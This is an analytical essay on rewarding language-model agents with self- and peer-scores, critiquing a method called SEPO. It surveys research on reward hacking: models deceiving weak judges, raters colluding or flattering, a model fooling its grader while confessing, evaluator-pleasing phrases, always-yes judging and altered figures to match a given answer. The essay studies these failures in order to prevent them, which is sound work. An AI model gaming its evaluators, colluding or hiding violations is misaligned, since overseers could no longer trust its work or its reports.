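Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, prompted models to write false but convincing answers and asked other models to grade them from 1 to 10. When the writer was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the grades were worse than random guessing at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. Li and colleagues' mixed pair, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, falls just short of that range. In a separate test of whether grades tracked correctness, the correlation was −0.02 for a judge with half a billion parameters and 0.24 for one with 7 billion. Correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for good scores. Because the models were instructed to deceive, these experiments show how easily a rater can be misled, not how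 often training produces an agent that exploits this.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

SEPO rewards an agent based on the scores it reports, whereas peer prediction, a method from economics for collecting honest answers when nobody can check them, rewards an agent based on how well its report helps predict someone else's.

Qiu and colleagues' version has three roles. A source and a target each answer the same question, and an expert, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how probable the target's answer is, with and without seeing the source's. The source receives

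log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

and its total adds this up over all targets and experts. To get the probabilities, Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question, and read off the log-probability that it assigns to the target's actual text. The expert can also receive a reward for accurate probabilities, though their experiments did not need one.

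The same reward could apply to ratings. Suppose half of a Thinker's messages are good, and two raters independently judge each message correctly 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time. Each receives log(0.68 / 0.5), or +0.31, when they agree and log(0.32 / 0.5), or −0.45, when they disagree, for an average of +0.07. If one rater switches to flattery and always reports "good" while the expert still treats it as honest, it agrees with the other rater only half the time, and its average reward falls to −0.07.

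Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this payment, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by misreporting while the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The average honest payment equals the mutual information between the participants' answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and distorting an answer can't make it reveal more. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, and that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer.

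A second theorem drops the common prior and draws everyone's beliefs from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and experts both reach at least

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be associated, L₀ limits how far different agents' beliefs can diverge, |A| is the number of possible answers, and ε is the gain from lying that the theorem allows. With I₀ and L₀ both equal to 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires well over a thousand participants and as many experts. This condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but the theorem provides no guarantee for a team of two.

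Coordination is a bigger problem. If both raters always report "good", the expert can predict each report without seeing the other, and both receive zero reward. Honest reporting would give both a higher reward, but neither gains by becoming honest alone, so training gives them no signal to change. Raters can also get much more than the honest reward by basing their reports on the same irrelevant feature. Suppose both report "good" exactly when the Thinker's message is long, which it is half the time. They always agree, and once the expert has learned the pattern, each receives log 2, or 0.69, about ten times the honest reward. The honesty proof does not rule this out, because message length is visible to both raters rather than a private judgement.

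Two agents built from the same model may not need to coordinate to be rewarded for a wrong answer. If they share a flaw, such as the faulty rule that led to 129, peer prediction rewards them for agreeing on the mistake.

The theorems do not cover collusion, but Qiu and colleagues tested the method with several deceivers at once. They used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and varied how many were told to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, was more robust, though its results were mixed when three copies were deceptive.

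Qiu and colleagues began their training experiment with a more favourable mix of three honest copies and one deceptive one. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones in 120,000 pairs, without using the answer key. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on grades from a judge with 7 billion. They take this as evidence that the method withstands optimisation pressure. But they collected the pairs in advance, so the model could not try new answers against the score and learn from what worked, as it would thousands of times when trained with GRPO.

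The method also depends heavily on the choice of expert. Qiu and colleagues argue that weak experts are better, because a strong expert can work out the answer alone and learns little from the source. When they compared honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions with an expert of half a billion parameters, 77% with one of 1.5 billion, 44% with one of 3 billion and 74% with one of 7 billion. The 44% is below chance, and the results are too irregular to support a simple rule about size. In the separate test of correctness, the correlation was 0.19 for the half-billion expert and −0.16 for the 7-billion one, so the largest expert tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

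How well scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across categories within mathematics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Answer keys are easiest to find in mathematics, so peer prediction seems to work best where a verifier is already available. It could still be useful there for rating intermediate messages, which an answer key does not cover.

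### Taking an agent's own share out of its hands

A different remedy is to ensure that an agent's report cannot affect its own reward. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) takes this approach to dividing a profit among a group, such as business partners, who each have an opinion about who deserves what.

Each participant reports only how the others compare, for instance that Bob deserves twice as much as Carol. A division rule is impartial if nobody's report affects their own share, and consensual if it produces the agreed division whenever all the reports are compatible with one. With three participants, exactly one rule meets both conditions. Alice's share under it is

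1 / (1 + Bob's ratio of Carol to Alice + Carol's ratio of Bob to Alice)

If Bob thinks Carol deserves half as much as Alice, and Carol thinks Bob deserves half as much as Alice, then Alice gets 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or half the dollar, regardless of her own opinion.

The drawback is that the rule pays out the whole dollar only when the reports are compatible. Suppose Alice thinks Bob deserves twice as much as Carol, Bob thinks Carol deserves twice as much as Alice, and Carol thinks Alice deserves twice as much as Bob. Each gets 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 29 cents, so about 14 cents go unpaid.

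De Clippel and colleagues construct impartial and consensual rules for four or more participants that always pay out the whole dollar. The rules split the dollar into as many equal parts as there are participants and assign each part a different residual claimant. They divide each part among the other participants, ignoring the claimant's opinion, and give the claimant whatever is left. A later method, from *A New Approach to Impartial Division* (2019), also allocates the whole dollar, but when an allocation fits everyone's views, the method guarantees only a result close to that allocation.

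SEPO has two agents, and an impartial division of a fixed total between two agents must ignore their reports. Impartiality means that the Solver's report cannot change the Solver's weight. Since the two weights sum to one, that report cannot change the Thinker's weight either. The same argument applies to the Thinker's report.

The simplest fix is to drop the fixed total, which a training reward does not need. Each agent's bonus could be its partner's score for it, minus the group average. An agent would then gain nothing by marking down its partner. If an agent's score tokens are trained only on that agent's own reward, the bonus would put no systematic pressure on them either, for the same reason that the verifier doesn't. Agents capable of planning around the reward could still collude by inflating each other's scores in selected rollouts, which SEPO's fixed total prevents.

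Impartiality also gives an agent no reason to report carefully, which matters more for training than for partners splitting a profit. De Clippel and colleagues show that honest reporting is weakly dominant, meaning that an agent can never do better by lying. But because its report cannot affect its own reward, it can never do worse by lying either. Its scores therefore stay about as accurate as the underlying model makes them.

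### Rewarding the self-report separately

An agent can also earn a separate reward for an accurate self-report, as long as admitting a fault doesn't reduce its reward for the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. After the model answers, it is told to write a report that lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each of those things, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the report for honesty alone. That grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, and nothing the model admits in the report lowers it.

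*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026; quoted in Willison, 2026) compares rewarding a model's confessions to running an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated on the task can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. Under SEPO, by contrast, a Solver that admits it contributed little to a success gives up part of its bonus.

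On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of the violations. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it left 22% of its violations unreported.

The more informative experiment used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with its answers, whose apparent quality rose while their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. That is plausible for a blatant trick, such as annotating sentences with false word counts, but less convincing for subtle faults, where a report that everything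 is fine may be as hard to check as the answer itself. A model that can predict what the grader will miss also has less reason to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions occurred because the model had not detected its mistake. Separate rewards do not help in these cases. A Solver that relies on a faulty rule likewise fails to detect the mistakes the rule causes.

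Credit assignment is a further difficulty because SEPO collects ratings in order to change rewards, whereas OpenAI uses confessions for monitoring and can keep them from affecting the answer's reward. If admitting a mistake lowered the reward for the Thinker's message, the Thinker would again have an incentive to hide its mistakes. Training for a pair of agents could avoid this by letting each agent's ratings affect only its partner's bonus and rewarding each agent separately for rating accurately. The separate reward would give agents a reason to rate carefully, which impartiality alone does not, but it requires an independent way to tell whether a rating was accurate.

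## What happens when self-evaluation is the main reward

SEPO uses the agents' ratings only to adjust a verified reward. Other methods remove the verifier and train a model mainly on its own judgement of its work. This would be very useful if it worked reliably, because most tasks have no answer key. But in several experiments, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward the model gave itself kept rising.

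### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used this approach to train Llama 2 70B to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and rated each answer out of 5 by averaging three of its own scores. Training made the best-scoring answer more likely relative to the worst-scoring one. The resulting model repeated the process, writing and scoring new answers.

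M1 is the model before any self-rewarding, and M2 and M3 are the models after one and two rounds. GPT-4 compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and preferred M1's 9.9% of the time, M2's 15.4% and M3's 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge. M1 ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans 78.7% of the time, and M3 did so 81.7% of the time.

Results on tests with an answer key were less favourable. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. It stayed level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These losses are small, and Yuan and colleagues note that their training prompts had little to do with such tests. Average answer length also grew from 1,092 to 2,552, and they acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher ratings.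 Yuan and colleagues themselves preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which is some evidence that the gain wasn't only a quirk of GPT-4's judgments.

The study did not compare the model's scores with known correct answers, and it left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading. It ran only two rounds of self-rewarding, which gave the model little opportunity to do so.

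### Rewarding the probability of a "Yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained for much longer, on problems with known answers. Their method, RLME, gives an evaluator the problem, the complete solution and the final answer extracted from it, and asks "Is the answer correct?" The reward is

r = log P("Yes")

where P("Yes") is the probability that the evaluator assigns to that reply. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.1 gives −2.30. In the main experiment, the model in training was also the evaluator, with whatever parameters it had at that point.

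Training compares six solutions to each problem, as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

This reward provides a signal even when all six solutions are right or all six are wrong. Suppose all six are wrong and the evaluator gives five of them a 0.5 probability of being correct and the sixth 0.8 because it sounds more certain. The sixth gets an advantage of +0.39 and the others get −0.08 each, so RLME makes the most convincing wrong solution more likely. An answer key would have given all six the same reward and produced no update.

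Using self-evaluation as the main reward did no visible harm at first. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. An answer counts only if it is a single integer inside a box, which a pretrained model often gets wrong at first, and the evaluator is instructed to treat an answer it can't find as incorrect. Even so, across six runs the model's accuracy stayed close to that of an otherwise identical model trained on the true answers, so the self-evaluation was clearly good enough to teach what the answer key taught.

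When training continued well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food, and the task is to find how much more they must order to reach an $18 minimum. The correct answer is 3, but the model wrote "Answer: 12" before doing any calculation, then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12 and put 12 in the box.

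Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed. The evaluator reads the whole solution before replying, so a statement that the answer is correct can raise the probability of "Yes" even if the mathematics is unchanged. Solutions that happen to contain such statements get slightly higher rewards, so training makes these statements more common.

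### More evaluators

Accuracy also peaked and then declined when frozen copies of SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B judged the solutions, so a model can learn to mislead a judge even when the judge's parameters never change.

Rentschler and Roberts then combined four evaluators: the model in training and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes", so one low probability reduced it considerably. If three evaluators assigned "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth assigned 0.1, the reward was the same as if all four had assigned 0.52. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found text patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

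This collapse is discouraging for teams whose members judge each other without a verifier. It required no collusion, since three of the four evaluators were frozen and gained nothing by approving a wrong answer. Agents being trained would also have the incentives to misreport that arise in SEPO, but without SEPO's verified reward.

### How many true answers prevent collapse

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers made a large difference. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the text the evaluator read for a random share of the training prompts, but did not show it to the model writing the solution. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended run when the evaluator had answers for 10% of prompts. It declined only slightly when the evaluator had answers for 1%, or roughly 75 of the approximately 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

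They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. Another possible explanation is the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose honest solutions are right 97% of the time and the evaluator gives them a 0.97 probability of being correct, while it gives a persuasive but wrong solution 0.99. On an ordinary prompt, the persuasive solution earns log(0.99 / 0.97), or about 0.02, more than an honest one. When the evaluator can see the true answer, assume it gives right solutions 0.99 and wrong ones 0.01. The persuasive solution then earns about 4.5 less on average. If the evaluator sees the answer on 1% of prompts, the expected loss from persuasion is 0.045, more than twice the expected gain. The model can't avoid this loss by being honest only on those prompts, because it can't distinguish them from the rest.

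The deterrent depends on the logarithm. If the reward were the probability itself, the expected gain from persuasion would be about 0.020 and the expected loss less than 0.010, so persuasion would raise the expected reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also weaken the deterrent, because it rescales every group to a similar spread and so removes most of the extra weight of a badly failed check. The 1% figure might therefore give a different result in an ordinary GRPO run.

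The share of prompts that need true answers also depends on how hard the problems are. With the numbers above, about 0.5% of prompts would need them for persuasion to stop raising the average reward. If honest solutions were right only half the time and the evaluator gave them 0.5, persuasion would gain 0.68 on an ordinary prompt and lose 2.3 on a checked one, so the necessary share would rise to about 23%. These figures are illustrative and leave out the effect of the true answers on the evaluator itself, but they suggest that GSM8K, where the model soon solves over 90% of the problems honestly, is a favourable case. Rentschler and Roberts tested the remedy with only one small model and this one easy dataset, so 1% is not a general threshold.

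### When the judge becomes lenient

When one model both writes and judges responses, its reward can also rise because it judges more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in instruction following with Command R7B, a model of about seven billion parameters. A separate model first turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a request to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist would include questions about the number of bullet points, the subject and the forbidden word. Command R7B wrote several responses to each prompt, then answered the questions for each response. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of yes answers, so a response with two yes answers out of three gets 2/3.

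Training can increase this reward by improving the responses or by making the model answer yes more readily. Both changes affect the same parameters, and the reward doesn't favour better responses over more lenient judging. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the responses it tends to write. As it accepts more of their faults, poor responses get higher rewards and the difference between good and bad ones shrinks. Once it answers yes to everything, every response gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward can no longer correct the damage. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

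The training included several safeguards. The model judged each checklist item up to eight times, which reduced the noise in the reward. It also practised judging on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. The training procedure labelled those responses "satisfied" if at least 75% of the votes were yes and "not satisfied" if at most 37.5% were. A penalty also lowered the rate of yes votes on items from responses that had failed at least one requirement.

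A milder penalty worked better. IFEval accuracy after 100 steps was 74.8% with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 75.6% with a weight of 0.1. Adding the model's recent responses to its judging practice raised accuracy to 76.3%, and increasing the votes per item from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. These gains are small and come from a few settings, so they don't establish how much each safeguard contributes. The table compares the best result with those from other judges.

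| Judge of the responses | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model in training, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model in training, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| The initial model, frozen | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, frozen | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, frozen | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact rule-based checks | 200 | 87.2% |

Freezing the initial model as judge avoided the collapse, at least for 200 steps, but also eliminated the improvement. The run with all the safeguards improved, but it lasted a quarter as long as the run that reached 55.1%, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards prevent collapse for 400 steps. It also depended on known labels for the judging examples. Training a judge on verified labels is a separate method, and without those labels the gain might have been smaller or absent.

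The external judges were far from accurate. Both GPT-OSS models approved about 28% of the checklist items that the initial model's responses had failed. Training on their judgements still raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points within 200 steps, so a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful, provided that the mistakes don't become more frequent during training. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of a judge's independence from that of its ability, because the GPT-OSS models are probably also better judges than Command R7B.

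### Agreement in place of correctness

A model can also assess its answers without writing any judgement. If it attempts a problem many times, the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is, at least on problems within its ability. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sample 32 solutions, treat the most common final answer as correct, and give a reward of 1 to every solution that agrees with it and 0 to the rest.

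They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each set. With MATH and with past problems from AIME, an American competition, it did about as well as training on true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and a boxed 1. The model also collapsed when trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data, and the larger Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO too.

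The failure begins with problems on which the majority is wrong. If 18 of the 32 solutions to the earlier question about three-digit multiples of 7 give 129 and 14 give the correct 128, the wrong solutions get a reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues compare each solution with the average of the other 31, so the advantage is +0.45 for each wrong solution and −0.58 for each right one. The wrong majority is likely to be larger on the next attempt. Once all 32 solutions agree, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from the problem, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

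That explains confident mistakes on particular problems, but not why a model gives the same answer to every problem. The reward doesn't depend on the question, so a model that always answers 1 gets full marks on every problem. Hard problems could plausibly lead a model to do this. If 32 attempts at a hard problem produce 25 different answers, with 1 appearing four times and no other answer more than twice, the method treats 1 as correct, even though seven-eighths of the attempts gave a different answer. If small numbers often win such votes, training rewards guessing a small number across many unrelated problems, and the model can eventually earn the reward without reading the question.

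The remedies that worked are consistent with this account. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy reached a level comparable to training on the full set with true answers. It did not collapse during three passes through the data, though the easier problems may only postpone the collapse. They could identify these problems without an answer key, by measuring how often the original model's answers agreed. The share of agreeing answers soon settled at about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain by cheating, but it also had little left to learn from the problems.

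Another remedy was to compute the original model's majority answers once and use them as fixed labels. Accuracy then stayed stable, at about the best level reached with the moving majority. The fixed labels contain the original model's mistakes, but a model that always answers 1 gets a reward only on problems where the original majority answer was also 1.

They also held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy on several other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping when accuracy peaked on this small sample would have preserved most of the gain. Unlike the 1% in RLME, these answers never affect a reward, so they cannot remove the incentive to cheat, but they can show that accuracy has begun to fall.

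### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically for self-rewarding loops in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In their analysis, the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it, so each round shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones.

Suppose a model answers 129 with probability 0.5, 128 with probability 0.4 and something else with probability 0.1. With one choice of training strength, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of 129 rises to 0.60 after one round and 0.86 after three. The process amplifies whichever answer starts ahead, so if 128 had started at 0.5 and 129 at 0.4, 128 would have reached 0.86 instead.

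The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure after T rounds, where "unsure" means that it gives its most likely response a probability of at most 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, that share is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × (1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2))

Here n is the number of training examples per round, c is the model's lowest probability for its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely. The starting condition κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the initial probability of the most likely response, so it is 2 if that probability is always 0.5 and 100 if it is always 0.01. The theorem also assumes that the ideal result of each update is among the models that training can reach.

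The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues say this is why repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, whereas they prove that a single round can fail. But under their definitions, the most likely response always has a probability of at least c, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first. Additional rounds can therefore reduce this bound by at most a factor of two.

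The "optimal response" in the theorem is the model's own most likely response, whether or not it is correct, so a model that always answers 1 meets the theorem's standard of success perfectly. Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against collapse, but this can mean only that the model doesn't become less confident in its answers. It doesn't rule out the collapse on DAPO, where the model's answers became more consistent.

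The theory still helps explain the early gains. Concentrating probability on the most likely answer raises accuracy if that answer is right on more problems than a typical attempt. Shafayat and colleagues found that, before training, majority votes were more accurate than single attempts on their test sets. Self-rewarding can exploit this gap, but if the model usually gets a problem wrong in the same way, becoming more confident lowers its accuracy on that problem. The theory is less relevant to Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the model writes a grade out of 5 and may well give a high grade to an unlikely response.

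### Credit for individual steps without an answer key

Majority voting gives one reward to a complete solution, so it has the same credit-assignment problem as rewarding a verified outcome. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that answer questions by searching for information over several turns. Its method, SIOP, rewards each turn without an answer key and also tries to correct misleading majorities.

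SIOP first samples several complete attempts and groups the final answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a separate model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Each group gets a weight proportional to

(share of attempts) × exp(η × evidence)

where "evidence" measures how well the retrieved texts support the answer, and η sets how much that support counts. Suppose that five of eight attempts give a wrong answer with an evidence score of 0.2, and three give the right answer with a score of 0.7. With η = 0, the weights are simply 0.625 and 0.375. With η = 2, they become 0.38 and 0.62, so the evidence outweighs the majority.

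The reward for a turn is the weight of the attempt's final answer multiplied by the change in that answer's log-probability during the turn. Suppose an attempt ends with the right answer, which has a weight of 0.62. A search that raised the model's probability for that answer from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.62 × log 4, or 0.86, while a search that left the probability unchanged gets nothing. This separates useful searches from unhelpful ones even when every attempt ends with the same answer. The last turn also receives a reward based on the weight of the final answer.

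An attempt that leads to the wrong answer can earn credit in the same way. If one of its searches raises the probability of that answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the turn earns 0.38 × log 4, or 0.53. SIOP compares all turns from the same question, so this smaller reward may still fall below average, but whether it does depends on the weights. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can win the majority when the model has a consistent bias or the search returns misleading text. When the text is misleading, the evidence score may also support the wrong answer.

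In the reported results on seven sets of questions that require searching, SIOP consistently outperformed methods that reward only final answers without a verifier, and its average came close to that of a method trained on true answers. Part of the advantage may come from the retrieved texts. The agent selects these texts but does not write them, so the reward is harder to manipulate than a self-score, although an agent could still learn to search for pages that support its existing answer.

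### Judging what an answer key leaves out

Self-evaluation can also catch faults that an answer key misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the prompt during training, so exact matching rewarded a model for copying it. At test time they inserted a random answer instead. One problem described a program with 60 downloads in the first month, 180 in the second and 126 in the third, and the prompt gave the total as 540. The model correctly calculated 366, then changed the third month to 300 to make the total 540.

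Training on the true answers produced this habit, and so did asking the evaluator whether the answer was correct. When the evaluator instead judged whether the solution led logically from the question to its answer, even if that answer didn't match, the model largely ignored the inserted number and solved over 80% of the problems. Self-evaluation did better here because the verifier's reward had an obvious shortcut.

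Rentschler and Roberts also combined verified and self-evaluated rewards when they trained a model to answer questions about a passage. One reward was for matching the known answer, and the other was based on the model's own judgement of its response, including whether the passage supported it. On 300 test questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for training on the known answers alone. On ordinary questions, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

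Most of that loss came from DROP, a set of questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Accuracy there was 50.7% with the verified reward alone and 24.2% with the combined reward, below the untrained model's 33.3%. The model may have judged some correct calculations to be unsupported because their answers did not appear in the passage. Rentschler and Roberts scaled both rewards to the same spread before adding them, which gave the self-evaluation about as much influence as the verified reward.

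## Capping the influence of self- and peer-scores

Li and colleagues describe the verified outcome as SEPO's "dominant signal" and say the agents' scores only redistribute credit around it. SEPO's cap on the bonus guarantees this dominance only in the sense that every success earns more than every failure. It does not guarantee that an agent never gains by accepting a lower chance of success in return for better scores, or that the verifier supplies most of each update to the model.

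### What the cap rules out

With centred scores, every success in SEPO receives a reward above 0.8 and every failure receives one below −0.8. Without centring, rewards range from 1 to 1.2 for successes and from −1.2 to −1 for failures.

These ranges assume a rubric with no negative levels, such as one that starts at zero. If the two fused scores were 1 and −0.9, dividing each by their sum, 0.1, would give weights of 10 and −9. Without centring, a success with a weight of −9 would earn −0.8, and a failure with the same weight would earn +0.8.

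The cap is weaker when training compares ways of working that succeed at different rates, as it usually does, than when it compares a certain success with a certain failure. Suppose a Thinker can write cautious or confident messages, and the average weight in the group is 0.5. In the worst case, cautious messages get a weight of 0 when the pair succeeds and 1 when it fails, while confident messages get the reverse.

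| | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, succeeds with probability p | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2p − 1.1 |
| Confident, succeeds with probability q | 1.1 | −0.9 | 2q − 0.9 |

The averages are equal when q = p − 0.1, so the Thinker can trade 10 percentage points of success rate for better scores without losing reward. Without centring, it can trade about 9 points. The reward ranges alone would allow almost 20, but bonuses that extreme would require the group's average weight to be near 0 and near 1 at once.

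Real trades are probably much smaller. In the earlier misreporting example, an agent with an honest partner could move its weight from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. If it took 0.7 after every success and 0.3 after every failure, it would earn 1.04 and −0.96 respectively, enough to offset a loss of 2 points. That loss would still exceed SEPO's largest gain over shared reward on MATH500, 1.4 points.

A smaller coefficient shrinks the trade in proportion, so at 0.02 the worst case is 1 point instead of 10. But no coefficient above zero eliminates the trade, because two ways of working can have success rates that are arbitrarily close.

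### How normalisation undoes the cap

These calculations use SEPO's rewards before the training algorithm converts them into advantages. Suppose all four rollouts of a problem succeed and the Thinker's weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Its rewards are then 1, 1, 1.02 and 0.98. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.014, gives advantages of 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. A group with two verified successes, two failures and no bonuses gets smaller advantages, +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

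GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives every group the same overall size of update. In a group of four, the squared advantages sum to 4 unless all the rewards are identical. The coefficient therefore cancels in a same-outcome group. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.002 would shrink both the reward differences and the standard deviation a hundredfold, leaving the advantages unchanged. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but it matters only when the rewards are almost identical.

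*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weighted sums of rewards. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, a group of four wrong answers, only one of them short, gets rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the short wrong answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

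The cap works as intended when outcomes are mixed. If two rollouts succeed and two fail, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 within each pair, the advantages are +1.02, +0.98, −1.02 and −0.98, and the scores account for about 0.04% of the squared advantages. When every rollout in a group has the same outcome, the scores account for all of the squared advantages. Their overall share is therefore roughly the share of same-outcome groups, which was about 60% in the training logs of Yu and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. By this measure, SEPO's scores could contribute more to the update than the verifier does.

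That estimate is probably too high. Agents that choose from a few fixed levels may often give the same scores in all four rollouts, and then the group produces no update. Squared advantages also measure the size of individual updates, not their combined effect. Over many problems, updates from random scores partly cancel, while updates from correct answers tend to accumulate. But a consistent bias in the scores would also accumulate, and agents learn such a bias if inflating their scores increases their reward.

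Li and colleagues do not give the advantage formula they used for SEPO. Their formulas for CCPO divide by the group's standard deviation, so the SEPO formula probably does too.

### Keeping small rewards small

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division and use each reward's distance from the group mean. Rentschler and Roberts also do this, but because the division gives questions of different difficulty unequal influence. Without the division, the all-correct group has advantages of 0, 0, +0.02 and −0.02, while verified successes and failures in an evenly split group still get about +1 and −1. Dividing by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of problems would also preserve the ratio between these advantages, because it rescales every group by the same factor.

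Another option is to discard groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect, as DAPO does. The filter must use only the verified outcome. If it used SEPO's full reward, small differences in the self- and peer-scores would make an all-correct group look mixed, and the filter would keep it. If 60% of groups have a single outcome, training must sample an average of 2.5 groups for each one it keeps.

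The third approach normalises each reward separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute an advantage for every reward on its own and then add them:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − μ₂) / σ₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two rewards, and μ and σ are again the group's mean and standard deviation, now taken for each reward. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Because the weights apply after the division, the division cannot cancel them.

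For SEPO, r₁ would be the verified outcome and r₂ the signed bonus, added after a success and subtracted after a failure. The table compares the treatments, with weights of 1 and 0.2 for separate normalisation. The last column assumes that 60% of groups have a single outcome and that scores vary as in the examples.

| Treatment | All four succeed | Two succeed, two fail | Scores' share of squared advantages |
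|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0, 0, +1.41, −1.41 | +1.02, +0.98, −1.02, −0.98 | 60% |
| No division | 0, 0, +0.02, −0.02 | +1.02, +0.98, −1.02, −0.98 | under 0.1% |
| Same-outcome groups discarded | No update | +1.02, +0.98, −1.02, −0.98 | under 0.1% |
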